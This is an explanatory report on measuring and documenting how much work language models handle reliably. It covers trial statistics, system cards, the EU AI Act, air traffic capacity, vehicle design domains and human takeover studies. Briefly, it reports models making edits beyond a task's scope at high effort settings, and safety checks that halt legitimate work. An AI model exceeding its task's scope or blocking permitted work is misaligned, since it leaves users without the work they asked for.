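Establishing a high success rate takes many trials because failures are rare. If a system fails 1% of the time, the chance that it passes 300 independent trials in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or just under 5%. A developer who sees no failures in 300 trials can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. In general, *n* trials without a failure give a 95% upper bound of about 3/*n* on the failure rate.

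| Success rate to show | Trials, if none fails | Trials, if one fails | Ten loads on one axis, if none fails | Ten loads on each of three axes, if none fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 95 | 600 | 60,000 |
| 99% | 300 | 475 | 3,000 | 300,000 |
| 99.9% | 3,000 | 4,750 | 30,000 | 3,000,000 |

For instance, the last column covers every combination of ten text lengths, ten densities and ten rule counts. At a dollar per run, a three-axis test of an agent at the 99% level would cost $300,000.

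Testing many loads also makes it more likely that one will pass by luck. If the true failure rate is 1% at all ten loads, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will show no failures in 300 trials. A developer should therefore test the chosen limit again with new material.

Fitting a curve reduces the number of requests needed, because the results at each load also help to estimate success at nearby loads. Kutomanov covered 1,890 combinations of loads with an average of fewer than two requests per combination. But the result depends on the curve having the right shape.

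Testers can also save trials by concentrating them where success begins to fall. Dai and Fan, in *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, propose a simple load test in which a model counts repeated symbols until it fails. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) reports a counting limit of 317 for Claude Fable 5. Across 294 measurements, accuracy typically fell from above 80% to below 20% within a range only a tenth as wide as the limit itself. A sweep that jumped from 256 symbols to 512 would skip over such a drop, but a few coarse steps followed by many fine ones could locate it.

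Finding where the success rate drops doesn't show that it is high below that point. Claude Fable 5 made a few isolated errors at shorter lengths, and only many trials at those lengths could show how common such errors are. A single series of measurements is also unreliable. When the researchers repeated theirs, one series could give a limit 20% to 30% below the others.

### Trials that fail together

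All these numbers are for independent trials, but replacements in the same answer are not independent. A model that skips ten lines misses every replacement in them, and a request that is hard for one rule is often hard for the others. A thousand replacements in one answer therefore give much less information than one replacement in each of a thousand answers.

If each request contains *k* trials whose results have a correlation of *ρ*, then *n* trials are worth roughly

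*n* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With ten requests of 30 replacements each and a correlation of 0.1, the 300 trials are worth about 77. If none fails, the developer can put the failure rate below about 4%, but not below 1%.

Kutomanov cites an analysis by Evan Miller in which correcting for related questions made margins of error on real benchmarks up to three times as wide. Narrowing a margin that had tripled back to its original width would take about nine times as much data.

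Kutomanov's shift for each request is one way to account for this. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards institute NIST, recommends the same family of statistical models for AI benchmarks. The UK's AI Security Institute has built software for similar models and warns that methods that ignore such groupings can make a system look better or worse than it is.

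Adding requests to a test usually helps more than making each request longer. If one error makes the whole answer unusable, as a single wrong amount might in a payment file, the developer should count each answer as one trial.

### Loads that act together

Measuring each axis separately, with three sweeps of ten loads, takes 9,000 trials at the 99% level, while testing every combination takes 300,000. But separate sweeps never test two high loads at once, and their combined effect often isn't the sum of their separate effects.

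When GPT-4o mini had eight rules and a text with only eight different words, every word needed replacing, and it made about half of the replacements correctly. With eight rules and 64 different words, only one word in eight needed replacing, and it made almost all of the replacements correctly, even though the text was longer. A limit of "eight rules" would be too generous for the first text and too strict for the second.

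The effect of text length also depends on the position in the answer. At the beginning of an answer, doubling the length of the text lowered the logit by 1.4 to 1.8. Far into the answer, doubling it made almost no difference, because the position had already lowered performance. A developer who checked only the ends of long answers would wrongly conclude that text length hardly matters.

Server load tests can also miss interactions between models, because they usually run on hardware reserved for the test. Abdelfattah and colleagues found that other models on the same hardware can cut a model's throughput by 10% to 25%.

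A developer who can't run the full grid can do the separate sweeps and then test the combinations users are likely to produce. For the invoice model, that might be the largest batch of long, similar-looking invoices that arrives at the end of a quarter. This leaves many combinations untested, so the limit should apply only to the range the tests covered.

### From a synthetic limit to real work

Replacing *lake* with *stone* in a meaningless text has no practical use, and a model that can follow a certain number of these word rules can't be assumed to follow the same number of refund rules.

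Kutomanov proposes to close this gap by "weighing" prompts. A tester would add a company's real prompt to the word-replacement task and measure how much worse the model became at replacing words. If the model did as badly as it does with 12 extra rules, the prompt would weigh 12 rules. This assumes that a real prompt loads the model in the same way as extra word rules, which Kutomanov has not yet tested.

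The kinds of error probably carry over better than the numbers. In a study of program translation that Kutomanov cites, GPT-4o left out substantial parts of the code in 1.67% of cases for excerpts under 200 lines and in 47.4% for excerpts of about 700 lines. These omissions resemble the loss of place in long word lists. Kutomanov also cites a study of code repair in which GPT-5.5 fixed 82.3% of the programs correctly but made more than four times as many unnecessary edits as Claude Opus 4.7. Those edits resemble the unwanted changes, though the study did not vary load.

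Model rankings may also carry over to a new task better than load limits do. In the counting study, the measured capacity changed with the form of the task, but the models' ranking mostly stayed the same. The ranking may be enough for a company choosing a model, but an operator who must decide when to take over needs to know the limit.

The choice of tasks can change a result considerably, even when all the tasks come from realistic work. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that the choice of its roughly 230 tasks often leaves a time horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when graders judge the whole result than when automatic checks score it.

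When Abdelfattah and colleagues estimated server capacity for recommendation models, their estimates were off by up to 30% with invented requests and by 2% to 6% with recorded traffic. Using recorded traffic improved accuracy more than any improvement in the search method. They also compared their predictions with the capacity that Meta observed after 52 launches, and about 95% of the estimates fell between 14.8% too low and 10.6% too high. Their study did not cover language models that generate text, for which early trials gave less consistent results.

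A similar check is possible for answer quality. A developer could predict a limit from a synthetic test, then run recorded work with known answers at loads below, near and above it. If the success rate falls at the predicted load on several kinds of work, the cheaper synthetic test could replace some of the tests on recorded work after each model update. Kutomanov has not yet published such a comparison, so for now a synthetic limit is mainly useful for choosing which loads to test on real work.

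## What system cards, product documents and laws say about load

Operators can only act on a load limit if it is written down, and the obvious place for it is the model's documentation. Developers publish how much input a model accepts, and some add test scores for one or two ranges of input length, but readers can rarely tell from these figures how much work the model handles reliably. EU law will require some companies to tell customers what can lower a system's accuracy, but it does not mention load. Air traffic control and automated driving have used stated limits for years.

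### From model cards to system cards

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, short documents that list a model's intended uses and test results. The results would be broken down by group and condition because an average can hide a weakness. One of their examples was a program that detects smiles in photographs. When it labelled someone as smiling, it was wrong much more often for older men than for other groups.

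The proposal also suggests separate results for different cameras and conditions such as lighting. Load could be reported the same way, with separate results for 10, 100 and 1,000 items.

Some cards have since become very long. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 has more than 190 pages, of which about 135 deal with risks, safeguards, alignment and the model's welfare. Its section on long inputs is about one page long, down from about four in the card for Opus 4.6. The law partly explains the emphasis on risks and safeguards. Anthropic names California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice among the rules it follows, and under both, developers of the most powerful models are expected to assess severe risks, such as help with biological weapons. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) likewise begins with safeguards and misuse.

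### Accepting an input and handling it

OpenAI's model page for GPT-6 Astra lists a maximum input of 922,000 tokens. Software can check exactly whether an input fits that limit before the model starts work, but no similar check exists for reliability. Claude Sonnet 4.5, tested with a million-token window, mostly failed the MRCR search test on inputs near that length.

The same page lists limits on how much a customer can send per minute. On the lowest tier listed, the limits are 5,000 requests and a million tokens. A customer who sends all 5,000 requests can use an average of only 200 tokens on each, while one request of the maximum length uses 92% of the minute's tokens. On the highest tier, the limit of 40 million tokens allows 43 such requests a minute. These limits divide OpenAI's capacity among its customers, but a customer who stays within them still doesn't know how long an answer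 will take when the servers are busy.

The price also depends on length. Once a request exceeds 272,000 input tokens, OpenAI doubles the input price for the whole request and raises the output price by half. The input costs $2.72 at 272,000 tokens and $5.44 at 272,001. The increase more likely reflects the cost of processing long inputs than a drop in quality at that length, since GPT-6 Astra had a perfect score on OpenAI's search test between 256K and 512K tokens.

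Published speeds have a similar gap. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) advertises output up to 30% faster than the previous version's, and a fast mode that is up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price. Both figures are best cases, so someone with a deadline can't tell from them how slow the output might be. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports that, in a test at maximum effort, the answer began after about 232 seconds and then arrived at 103 tokens per second, so a 1,000-token answer would take about four minutes. These measurements are more useful for planning, but they don't show how the wait grows with the number of requests.

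### Two Claude cards compared

The system card for Claude Opus 4.6 shows that performance falls as the input grows. It gives scores for two ranges of input length on the MRCR search test and for two nominal lengths on GraphWalks, which tests whether a model can follow connections in a large network.

The fall on GraphWalks is larger than it looks because the "1M" score averages results from two prompt lengths. Anthropic explains that the "1M" version has 200 problems, half with about 256K tokens and half with 1,024K. If the shorter half scored 61.5 and the average is 41.2, the longer half scored about 20.9 (2 × 41.2 − 61.5).

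| Model and task | 256K tokens | Published "1M" score | Implied score at 1,024K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, counting steps | 61.5 | 41.2 | 20.9 |
| Opus 4.6, direct predecessors | 95.1 | 71.1 | 47.1 |
| Sonnet 4.5, counting steps | 44.9 | 25.6 | 6.3 |
| Sonnet 4.5, direct predecessors | 81.0 | 50.2 | 19.4 |

On the step-counting task, Opus 4.6 therefore lost about 41 points between the two lengths, twice the difference between its published scores. This assumes that the 256K score and the combined score come from the same or similar runs. If Anthropic used the same mixture for Claude Mythos 5, the scores of 91.1 and 79.4 that Agentpedia cites imply a score of about 67.7 on the longest problems. Mythos 5 would then have lost about 23 points, compared with a difference of about 12 between its published scores.

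Customers couldn't have repeated the full test because the longest GraphWalks problems exceeded the length limit of Anthropic's public service. The company ran those problems with an internal setting. A few MRCR problems were also too long, but leaving them out changed the score by less than one point.

The card also shows how much a score can depend on who runs the test. An outside tester measured GPT-5.2 at 63.9% on the shorter MRCR inputs, while OpenAI had reported 70.0%, and Anthropic printed both figures. Anthropic also corrected two faults in GraphWalks. The public version gave no credit to a model that correctly answered that no points qualified, and its instructions left unclear whether "depth N" meant exactly N steps or up to N. The corrections improve the test, but they make it unsafe to compare Anthropic's scores with results from the original version.

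The long-context section of the Opus 5 card has only one test, ProgramBench. The model receives a compiled program and its documentation and has to write new code that behaves the same way. The programs range from small command-line tools to the database SQLite. Anthropic left out 34 of the 200 programs because their original versions failed more than a tenth of the hidden tests. The model worked on each remaining program in five sessions, each starting from the previous session's code with a new allowance of up to a million tokens. Opus 5 passed 83% of the hidden tests after the first session and 93% after the fifth, compared with 80% and 90% for Opus 4.8.

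This shows that Opus 5 can do large programming jobs, and that four more sessions remove more than half of the remaining failures. But the card doesn't show how success changes with session length, because Anthropic combines sessions of all lengths in one score. Splitting the score by length would help only a little, since larger programs are harder to rebuild and probably also need longer sessions. Passing 83% of tests also doesn't mean that 83% of the programs work, since a rebuilt database that fails one test in six may be useless.

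Anthropic considers ProgramBench a strong measure because its tasks resemble practical work. This is reasonable, since few people need a model to do tasks such as finding the fourth of eight similar poems. But a realistic test is a poor way to find a load limit if difficulty and length rise together. It would be best to publish both kinds of test. Instead, Anthropic has changed the tests from card to card: MRCR and GraphWalks for Opus 4.6, GraphWalks alone for Opus 4.8, and ProgramBench for Opus 5. The Opus 4.6 and Opus 5 cards have no long-context test in common, so a company that upgrades from one model to the other can't tell from the cards whether its load limit has risen or fallen.

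Anthropic's Opus 5 card already has many curves, mostly showing how scores change with cost, time or reasoning effort. One shows, with a 95% confidence band, what share of the ProgramBench tests the model would have passed if every run had stopped after a given number of seconds. These curves help a customer decide how much to spend on a task, while a load curve would show how much work the customer can safely put into it.

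The card also reports that on FrontierCode, a coding benchmark, Opus 5 scored worse at the highest effort settings because it made more changes than the task required. A short instruction to stay within the task's scope restored most of the lost performance. Deployers can use this result because it identifies the settings at which performance drops, the cause and a remedy.

### What the documents give a deployer

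| Document | Load result | Load axis | Success rate | Advice about load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 card | Scores for two ranges or lengths | Input length | Average score, no target | None in the long-context section |
| Claude Opus 5 card | One score per session, with all lengths combined | None varied separately | Average share of tests passed, no target | None in the long-context section |
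| GPT-6 Astra launch page | Scores for two ranges | Input length | Best average score at any effort, no target | Experimental note-keeping for long coding sessions |
| GPT-6 Astra model page | None | Maximum tokens per request, and requests and tokens per minute | None | None, but a higher price above 272,000 tokens |

None of these documents gives a load limit. Two scores can show that performance falls, but not whether it falls gradually or collapses somewhere between them. Each length result concerns a single request, so these results don't show how performance changes with the number of instructions, simultaneous tasks or concurrent requests on a server.

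The average scores also don't show how many answers were correct. An average match of 78% on MRCR could mean that 78 of 100 answers were perfect and 22 worthless, or that all 100 were slightly wrong. An operator might accept a model of the first kind if the bad answers were easy to recognise, but would have to check every answer from the second.

An average can also leave out attempts that produced no answer. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 scored 42 out of 42 on the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. On one problem, the model's first attempt used up the limit of 256,000 output tokens, so Anthropic had it try again at a lower effort setting. The system card discloses this, but a customer who saw only the score wouldn't know that the first attempt had produced no usable answer.

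OpenAI's launch page compares GPT-6 Astra with Claude and Gemini models in coding and computer use, but leaves their cells empty in the long-context table. OpenAI also notes that ChatGPT's output may differ slightly from the tested model's because of different system prompts and tools. System prompts and tools can add to the input, so a company that adds its own should test the complete product.

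The launch page warns that OpenAI's safety checks can slow or stop legitimate work. In ChatGPT, a user may have to review an action before the work continues, while in the API the task stops. Operators can plan for these interruptions because the page describes them and what follows. It does not describe what a user will notice when an input is too long for reliable reasoning.

Google's model cards are shorter. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* calls them "simple, structured overviews" of how a model was designed and evaluated. *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) lists long context among the tested abilities and refers to another page for the methods. It warns of slowness and timeouts. For further limitations it refers to *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, which refers to the card for Gemini 3.5 Flash, so a deployer has to open three cards to get the full list.

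All these cards and pages predate Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, whose own cards may give more detail.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act gives different duties to the company that makes a model, the company that builds a system from it and the organisation that uses the system. Suppose a software company uses an OpenAI model in a system that ranks emergency calls by urgency, and a city buys it. Under the Act, OpenAI is the provider of a general-purpose AI model, the software company is the provider of a high-risk AI system, and the city is the deployer. The dispatcher who can overrule the ranking is the operator.

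Article 13 requires the software company to supply instructions for use. They must state the level of accuracy that the company has tested and the city can expect, along with any "known and foreseeable circumstances" that may affect it. They must also cover the computing resources the system needs and the measures for human oversight.

Article 14 requires the software company to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate, the dispatcher must be able to understand the system's capacities (meaning its abilities, not how much work it can handle) and limitations, notice unexpected performance, and override or stop the system. The dispatcher must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

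Article 15 requires an appropriate and consistent level of accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life. The company must state in the instructions how accurate the system is and how it measured that accuracy. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and the Act mentions backups and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this.

None of the three articles mentions load, but Article 13 seems to cover it. If the software company has found that the ranking gets worse when 200 calls are waiting, that is a known circumstance affecting accuracy, so the instructions have to mention it. The requirement is less clear if the company has never tested 200 calls. A strict reading of "known and foreseeable" would allow it to say nothing, because it doesn't know of the problem. But a separate clause in the same article covers any "known or foreseeable" circumstance that may endanger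 health, safety or fundamental rights. A surge of emergency calls during a blackout is easy to foresee, so this clause probably requires a warning if the surge could lead to dangerous rankings.

Article 9 of the Act also covers part of what a load test needs. It requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they choose in advance, which could include a 99% success rate. But it doesn't specify the number of calls at which the system must meet those thresholds.

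These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, including ranking emergency calls and job applicants. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date was 2 August 2027. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council agreed to move these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, largely because the technical standards weren't ready. The standards could still settle the question of load, for example by requiring accuracy results at several loads.

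| Party in the example | Main duties | Date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, provider of the model | Document the model and inform companies that build on it (Article 53) | 2 August 2025 for new models |
| Software company, provider of the system | Test the system, state its accuracy and limitations, and design it for human oversight (Articles 9 and 13–15) | 2 December 2027 under the May agreement |
| City, deployer | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversight, monitor the system and suspend its use if it may be dangerous (Article 26) | 2 December 2027 under the May agreement |

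The city must monitor the system according to the instructions it receives, so if they contain no load limit, the dispatchers have no number to watch. The Act also requires the city to give its overseers the necessary training, authority and support, but does not limit how many calls or systems one person may oversee.

Most uses of language models aren't high-risk under the Act. A shop that uses a chatbot to count product reviews, for example, has no right to instructions under Article 13. The Act also leaves most requirements for automated cars to separate EU laws on vehicle approval.

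### The code of practice form

Article 53 of the EU AI Act already requires makers of general-purpose models to document them, whatever their customers use the models for. The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, provides a standard form for the documentation. Signing the code is voluntary, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all signed it.

The form has fields for the types of input and output and the maximum size of each. OpenAI could enter "922,000 tokens" as the maximum input size. These fields follow an annex to the Act that gives context window length as an example of maximum size. Of the texts discussed here, the annex comes closest to naming load. The form also covers intended uses, the necessary hardware and software, and how a model fits into other products, but it has no field for how often the model succeeds at different input lengths.

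Article 53 is somewhat broader than the form. It requires documentation that gives companies building on the model a good understanding of its capabilities and limitations. Signatories to the code also agree to give these companies further information they need for this purpose, normally within 14 days of a request. The software company in the example could therefore ask OpenAI for accuracy results at the input lengths it expects. OpenAI might reply that it has no such results for emergency calls, and the code doesn't clearly oblige it to run new tests. The city only uses the finished system, so it has no equivalent right to ask OpenAI.

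California's law requires developers of the most powerful models to publish basic facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions. The largest developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. Neither requirement covers ordinary accuracy under load.

### Declared capacity in air traffic control

Air traffic control states limits much more directly. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, recommends that authorities declare a capacity for each sector of airspace, which is the maximum number of aircraft the sector can accept in a given period, often an hour. Authorities take into account the route layout, equipment, weather and controllers' workload.

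One way to set the number is to simulate the controllers' work. EUROCONTROL, which coordinates air traffic across Europe, has used a method that assigns a time to each task, such as talking to a pilot or resolving a conflict, and adds up the times as traffic grows. A controller counts as overloaded when these tasks take more than 42 minutes of an hour, or 70%. The remaining time is for surprises and tasks the simulation doesn't count.

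In an invented example, each flight takes 50 seconds of routine work, and conflicts between flights add 0.325*n*² seconds an hour when *n* flights enter the sector. With 40 flights, the routine work takes about 33 minutes and the conflicts about 9, so the sector reaches its capacity. With 53 flights, the work fills almost the whole hour. A third more traffic uses up nearly all the spare time because the work from conflicts grows faster than the number of flights.

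Traffic managers compare this capacity with the flights that airlines have planned. If too many flights are due to enter a sector, the managers can split the sector between two teams of controllers, reroute some flights or delay departures. Delaying departures is a form of load shedding that happens before controllers have to handle the aircraft.

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration has used a different number, the monitor alert parameter, which counts aircraft that are in a sector at the same time. Its standard table starts from the average time that a flight spends in the sector. The values are roughly what one gets by allowing 36 seconds of a controller's work per flight:

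*N* = *T* × 60/36

where *T* is the average time in minutes. A sector that flights cross in six minutes has a value of 10, and one that they cross in nine minutes has a value of 15. The table stops at 18, however long the flights stay, and local managers can adjust the values. When the forecast exceeds the number, the software alerts a supervisor, who decides whether to act. The number is therefore a trigger for a decision and not a strict maximum.

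Neither number measures the chance of an error. The 70% threshold limits working time and is not based on a measured success rate. A simple count of aircraft also doesn't reflect how they are flying, so authorities set a separate number for each sector and lower it when a storm closes some routes. Still, the people responsible know the number beforehand and have agreed what to do when traffic is about to exceed it. A user of GPT-6 Astra can tell only when the input is too large for the server to accept.

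### The operational design domain of automated vehicles

Developers of automated vehicles state the conditions in which a vehicle may drive itself, called its operational design domain. The standard definition from the engineering association SAE International covers conditions such as road type, area, weather and time of day. For instance, Germany first approved Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot in 2021 for motorway traffic at up to 60 km/h.

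Some of these limits follow from the car's physical abilities. A car that travels at speed *v*, reacts after *t* seconds and brakes with deceleration *a* needs a distance of

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*)

to stop. With a reaction time of half a second and braking at 5 m/s², this is about 36 metres at 60 km/h and 128 metres at 120 km/h. Doubling the speed therefore requires sensors that can see about three and a half times as far. The UN regulation under which Drive Pilot gained approval originally had a speed limit of 60 km/h and required the sensors to detect objects at least 46 metres ahead.

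The car checks whether it is within its domain. If it is about to leave, for example because the motorway ends, it signals the driver to take over. Under the UN regulation, it normally has to give the driver at least ten seconds to respond before it begins to stop on its own. Fully driverless cars have no driver to take over, so California requires companies to describe the domain when they apply for a permit and to certify that their cars can't drive themselves outside it.

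Most of these conditions describe a situation rather than an amount of work, but load can be one of them. PAS 1883, a British specification for describing such domains, includes traffic density and volume. A developer could state that a car handles up to a certain number of pedestrians at a crossing, if the developer had measured this limit and the car could count pedestrians reliably.

Even a detailed operating domain for each car can miss load that builds up across a fleet. In the San Francisco blackout, Waymo's designers had planned for a car reaching a dark junction, but too many cars requested help at once. A car's cameras can't detect how many others are waiting, so the company has to set a fleet-wide limit on open requests and monitor their number centrally.

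## Experiments with people who supervise automation and take over from it

A published load limit helps only if operators act on it in time and in the right cases. Experiments with drivers, pilots and users of AI advice suggest that both are hard. Drivers who take over from an automated car usually have their hands on the wheel before they know what is happening around them. Information about a system's reliability often makes people follow its advice more or less overall, without helping them tell good advice from bad. Displays that show a system's current reliability have produced some of the more encouraging results.

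### How quickly drivers respond

Takeover time is the time a person needs, after an alert, to understand the situation and act well in it. Driving researchers usually measure the time until the driver first brakes, steers or presses a button, which is shorter and easier to record. Response time is a better name for this measure.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants, almost all in simulators. The average response time was 2.72 seconds, but averages for individual conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Drivers in the slowest condition had a 60-second countdown, so they had little reason to hurry. Comparisons within the same study show what makes drivers slower or faster.

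| Condition | Change in average response time |
|---|---|
| Long time limit instead of a short one | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device, such as a phone | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed before the alert* | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic on the road* | +0.49 s |
| Visual task without a device in the hand | +0.29 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual alert alone* | −1.41 s |

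An asterisk marks results from five or fewer studies.

The gain from a single earlier takeover matters for operators, because an operator who has not stepped in for months is more like a driver at the first takeover than at the second. Drivers given longer notice respond later, but they still have more time left when they do. Each extra second of notice delays the response by only 0.2 to 0.3 seconds, according to meta-analyses cited in *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021).

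The effect of heavy traffic is less certain. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, reports that response times were 10.8% shorter with each step up in traffic, probably because drivers were more alert. It also reports slower responses to urgent requests, whereas Zhang and colleagues found faster ones. In the same review, faster responses went together with harsher braking and steering, more wandering in the lane and somewhat more crashes, so a short response time is not necessarily a good sign.

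The average response time is also a poor basis for deciding how much notice to give. EE World describes an experiment by Eriksson and Stanton in which 26 drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over when nothing was urgent. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles and finds that response times typically have a long tail of slow drivers. If response times averaged 6 seconds with a standard deviation of 4 and followed a log-normal distribution, a common model for such times, half of the drivers would respond within 5 seconds, but one in 20 would need more than 13.

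### Control returns before understanding

In *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)*, Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath recorded the separate steps of a takeover. Their 60 participants, aged 20 to 76, sat in a simulated car travelling at 120 km/h. Some drove manually, some watched the automated system, and others read articles or played Tetris on a tablet until the car requested a takeover.

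| Step after the request | Time by which 90% of highly distracted drivers had done it |
|---|---|
| Look at the road | 3–4 s |
| Hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals | 6–7 s |
| Switch off the automation | 7–8 s |
| Look at a mirror and the speedometer | 12–15 s |

Many drivers were thus in control for several seconds before they checked their speed or the traffic behind them. They made these checks up to 5 seconds later than people who had been driving all along, and a car at 120 km/h travels about 167 metres in that time.

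A driver can glance at a mirror without understanding the traffic. In *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) showed 34 people traffic clips lasting 1 to 20 seconds. Their awareness of how many cars were around them improved with longer clips and levelled off between 7 and 12 seconds. In a simulator experiment from *Minimum time to situation awareness*, drivers who had been in control throughout detected nearly 40% more hazards than drivers who got control back 4 seconds before a hazard appeared.

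Drivers regain simple physical actions quickly because these are the same in every takeover, but they have to work out each traffic situation afresh. They can also take control while their attention is still elsewhere. In the UK Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025), 97 participants watched films, played games, read, did puzzles, drank or pretended to eat while a simulated car drove itself. Those using a phone often kept using it as they began to drive, which made their takeovers quick but not necessarily safe. Participants rarely looked at the mirrors. Some took longer than the ten seconds the rules for such cars allow, although the researchers had told them to take over only when they felt ready and safe.

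Liang and colleagues point out that drivers may mistake very early requests for false alarms and ignore them. They favour adapting the notice to the driver and the situation, but say this still needs more research.

### An average or the present situation

Suppose a model gets 99% of items right on nine days out of ten and 59% on the tenth, when the load is highest. Its average is 95%. An operator who knows only this average and checks the same share of the work every day will check too much on the nine quiet days and too little on the busy one.

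McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested a confidence display in a flight simulator. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches with a neural network that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half knew only the system's overall reliability, while the other half saw a continually updated display of its confidence. Pilots with the display had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice, were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and estimated the system's accuracy better. This is good evidence for live information, although the groups were small and the aid handled only one kind of problem.

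*Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* describes a similar experiment with 27 pilots, in which the form of the advice mattered. One group had no aid, one saw the condition of the aircraft, and one received commands. Both aids helped when their information was accurate. When it was wrong, pilots with an aid did worse than those without one, especially if the aid gave commands. A display that describes the problem leaves more of the reasoning to the pilot, which may make errors easier to catch.

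Telling operators how reliable automation is in each condition doesn't always help, however. *Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019) cites an experiment by Bagheri and Jamieson in which participants did three tasks at once, one of them with automation. Participants learned whether the automation would correct "slightly under 100%" of faults or "slightly above 50%". They seemed to do no better than people in an earlier study who had no such information, though a comparison between two studies is weaker evidence than a comparison with a control group.

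Du and colleagues suspected that people had received the wrong kind of reliability figure. In their simulation, 60 students used a joystick to keep drones level while a detector searched photographs for threats. The students could check the photographs themselves, but only by leaving the joystick task. Each student worked with a weaker detector (74% correct overall) and a stronger one (90%), and received one of three kinds of reliability figure.

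| Information, with values for the weaker detector | Accepted "no threat" unchecked, weaker | Accepted "no threat" unchecked, stronger | Total score, weaker | Total score, stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct overall: 74% | 47% | 80% | 10.6 | 12.2 |
| Correct when it gives an alarm: 54%; when silent: 92% | 84% | 91% | 11.0 | 12.2 |
| Detects 87% of threats; correctly clears 69% of safe cases | 38% | 60% | 9.9 | 11.4 |

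The students in the last group scored lowest because they checked too often and neglected the joystick task. Their figures are conditional on whether a threat is present, which an operator doesn't know. The second kind of figure is conditional on what the detector has just done, so the operator can use it directly.

Every group received a figure, so the experiment shows which figure works best but not whether any works better than giving no figure. Students who can't tell which silences are wrong should either trust them all or check them all, depending on how much harm a missed threat would do. Du and colleagues instead consider it close to optimal to trust about 92% of silences when 92% are correct.

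### Recent experiments with AI advice

Showing an AI system's confidence in each answer sometimes helps. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), people who saw confidence levels relied on the AI more when it was right and less when it was wrong, while explanations barely changed their reliance. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites medical work in which confidence scores improved diagnoses, and credits "model facts" labels, which resemble very short system cards, with helping clinicians judge how far to trust a model.

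Other experiments found a change in behaviour without a clear gain in accuracy. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants knew that the AI was right about 76% of the time. Those who also saw its estimated probability for each case recovered from 37.5% of its errors, compared with 16.2% for people who saw written explanations. But they agreed with the AI less often (75.8% against 84.2%), and their accuracy was not significantly higher. A calculated policy that automated some decisions and used people's answers for the others had the highest accuracy, 69.5%, compared with 60.5% for the best group of participants. Dividing the work may therefore help more than a better display, although nobody in the experiment worked under that policy.

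People can also follow advice more often without judging it any better. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) gave participants advice that was right 75% of the time. It counts reliance as appropriate when someone follows right advice or overrides wrong advice. Appropriate reliance rose from 61.8% with a single overall recommendation to 66.9% with explanations and separate advice for each type of input. The gain came from following the AI more often. With the single recommendation, people followed 68% of the right advice and 56% of the wrong advice, so they could barely distinguish the two. Following every recommendation would have scored 75%, better than any group.

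Warnings can also make people reject good advice. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment in which 400 people solved logic problems and estimated numbers from images. A permanent disclaimer, highlighted uncertain words, and advice that only implied the answer each reduced overreliance in at least some versions of the test. But they generally did not improve appropriate reliance, and some participants became more confident after a bad decision. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) cites a similar result, in which hedged language made people accept fewer answers without making them more accurate.

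*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that explaining the AI's uncertainty did not affect people's confidence or how much they said they relied on it, though some participants said they used the explanations to decide when to trust it less. Self-reported reliance accounted for only 18% of the variation in how often people agreed with the AI, so a survey can't replace a test of what they do.

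A confidence display can only improve decisions if people do better than the AI on the cases it is unsure about, and people often find the same cases hard. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 such cases, which a handover rule might pass to a person. The AI was right on 46 of them. Showing people the AI's top two answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right. Where it was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points and not statistically significant. This help raised accuracy by about 10 points across all the cases, but it did little for those where independent judgement mattered most.

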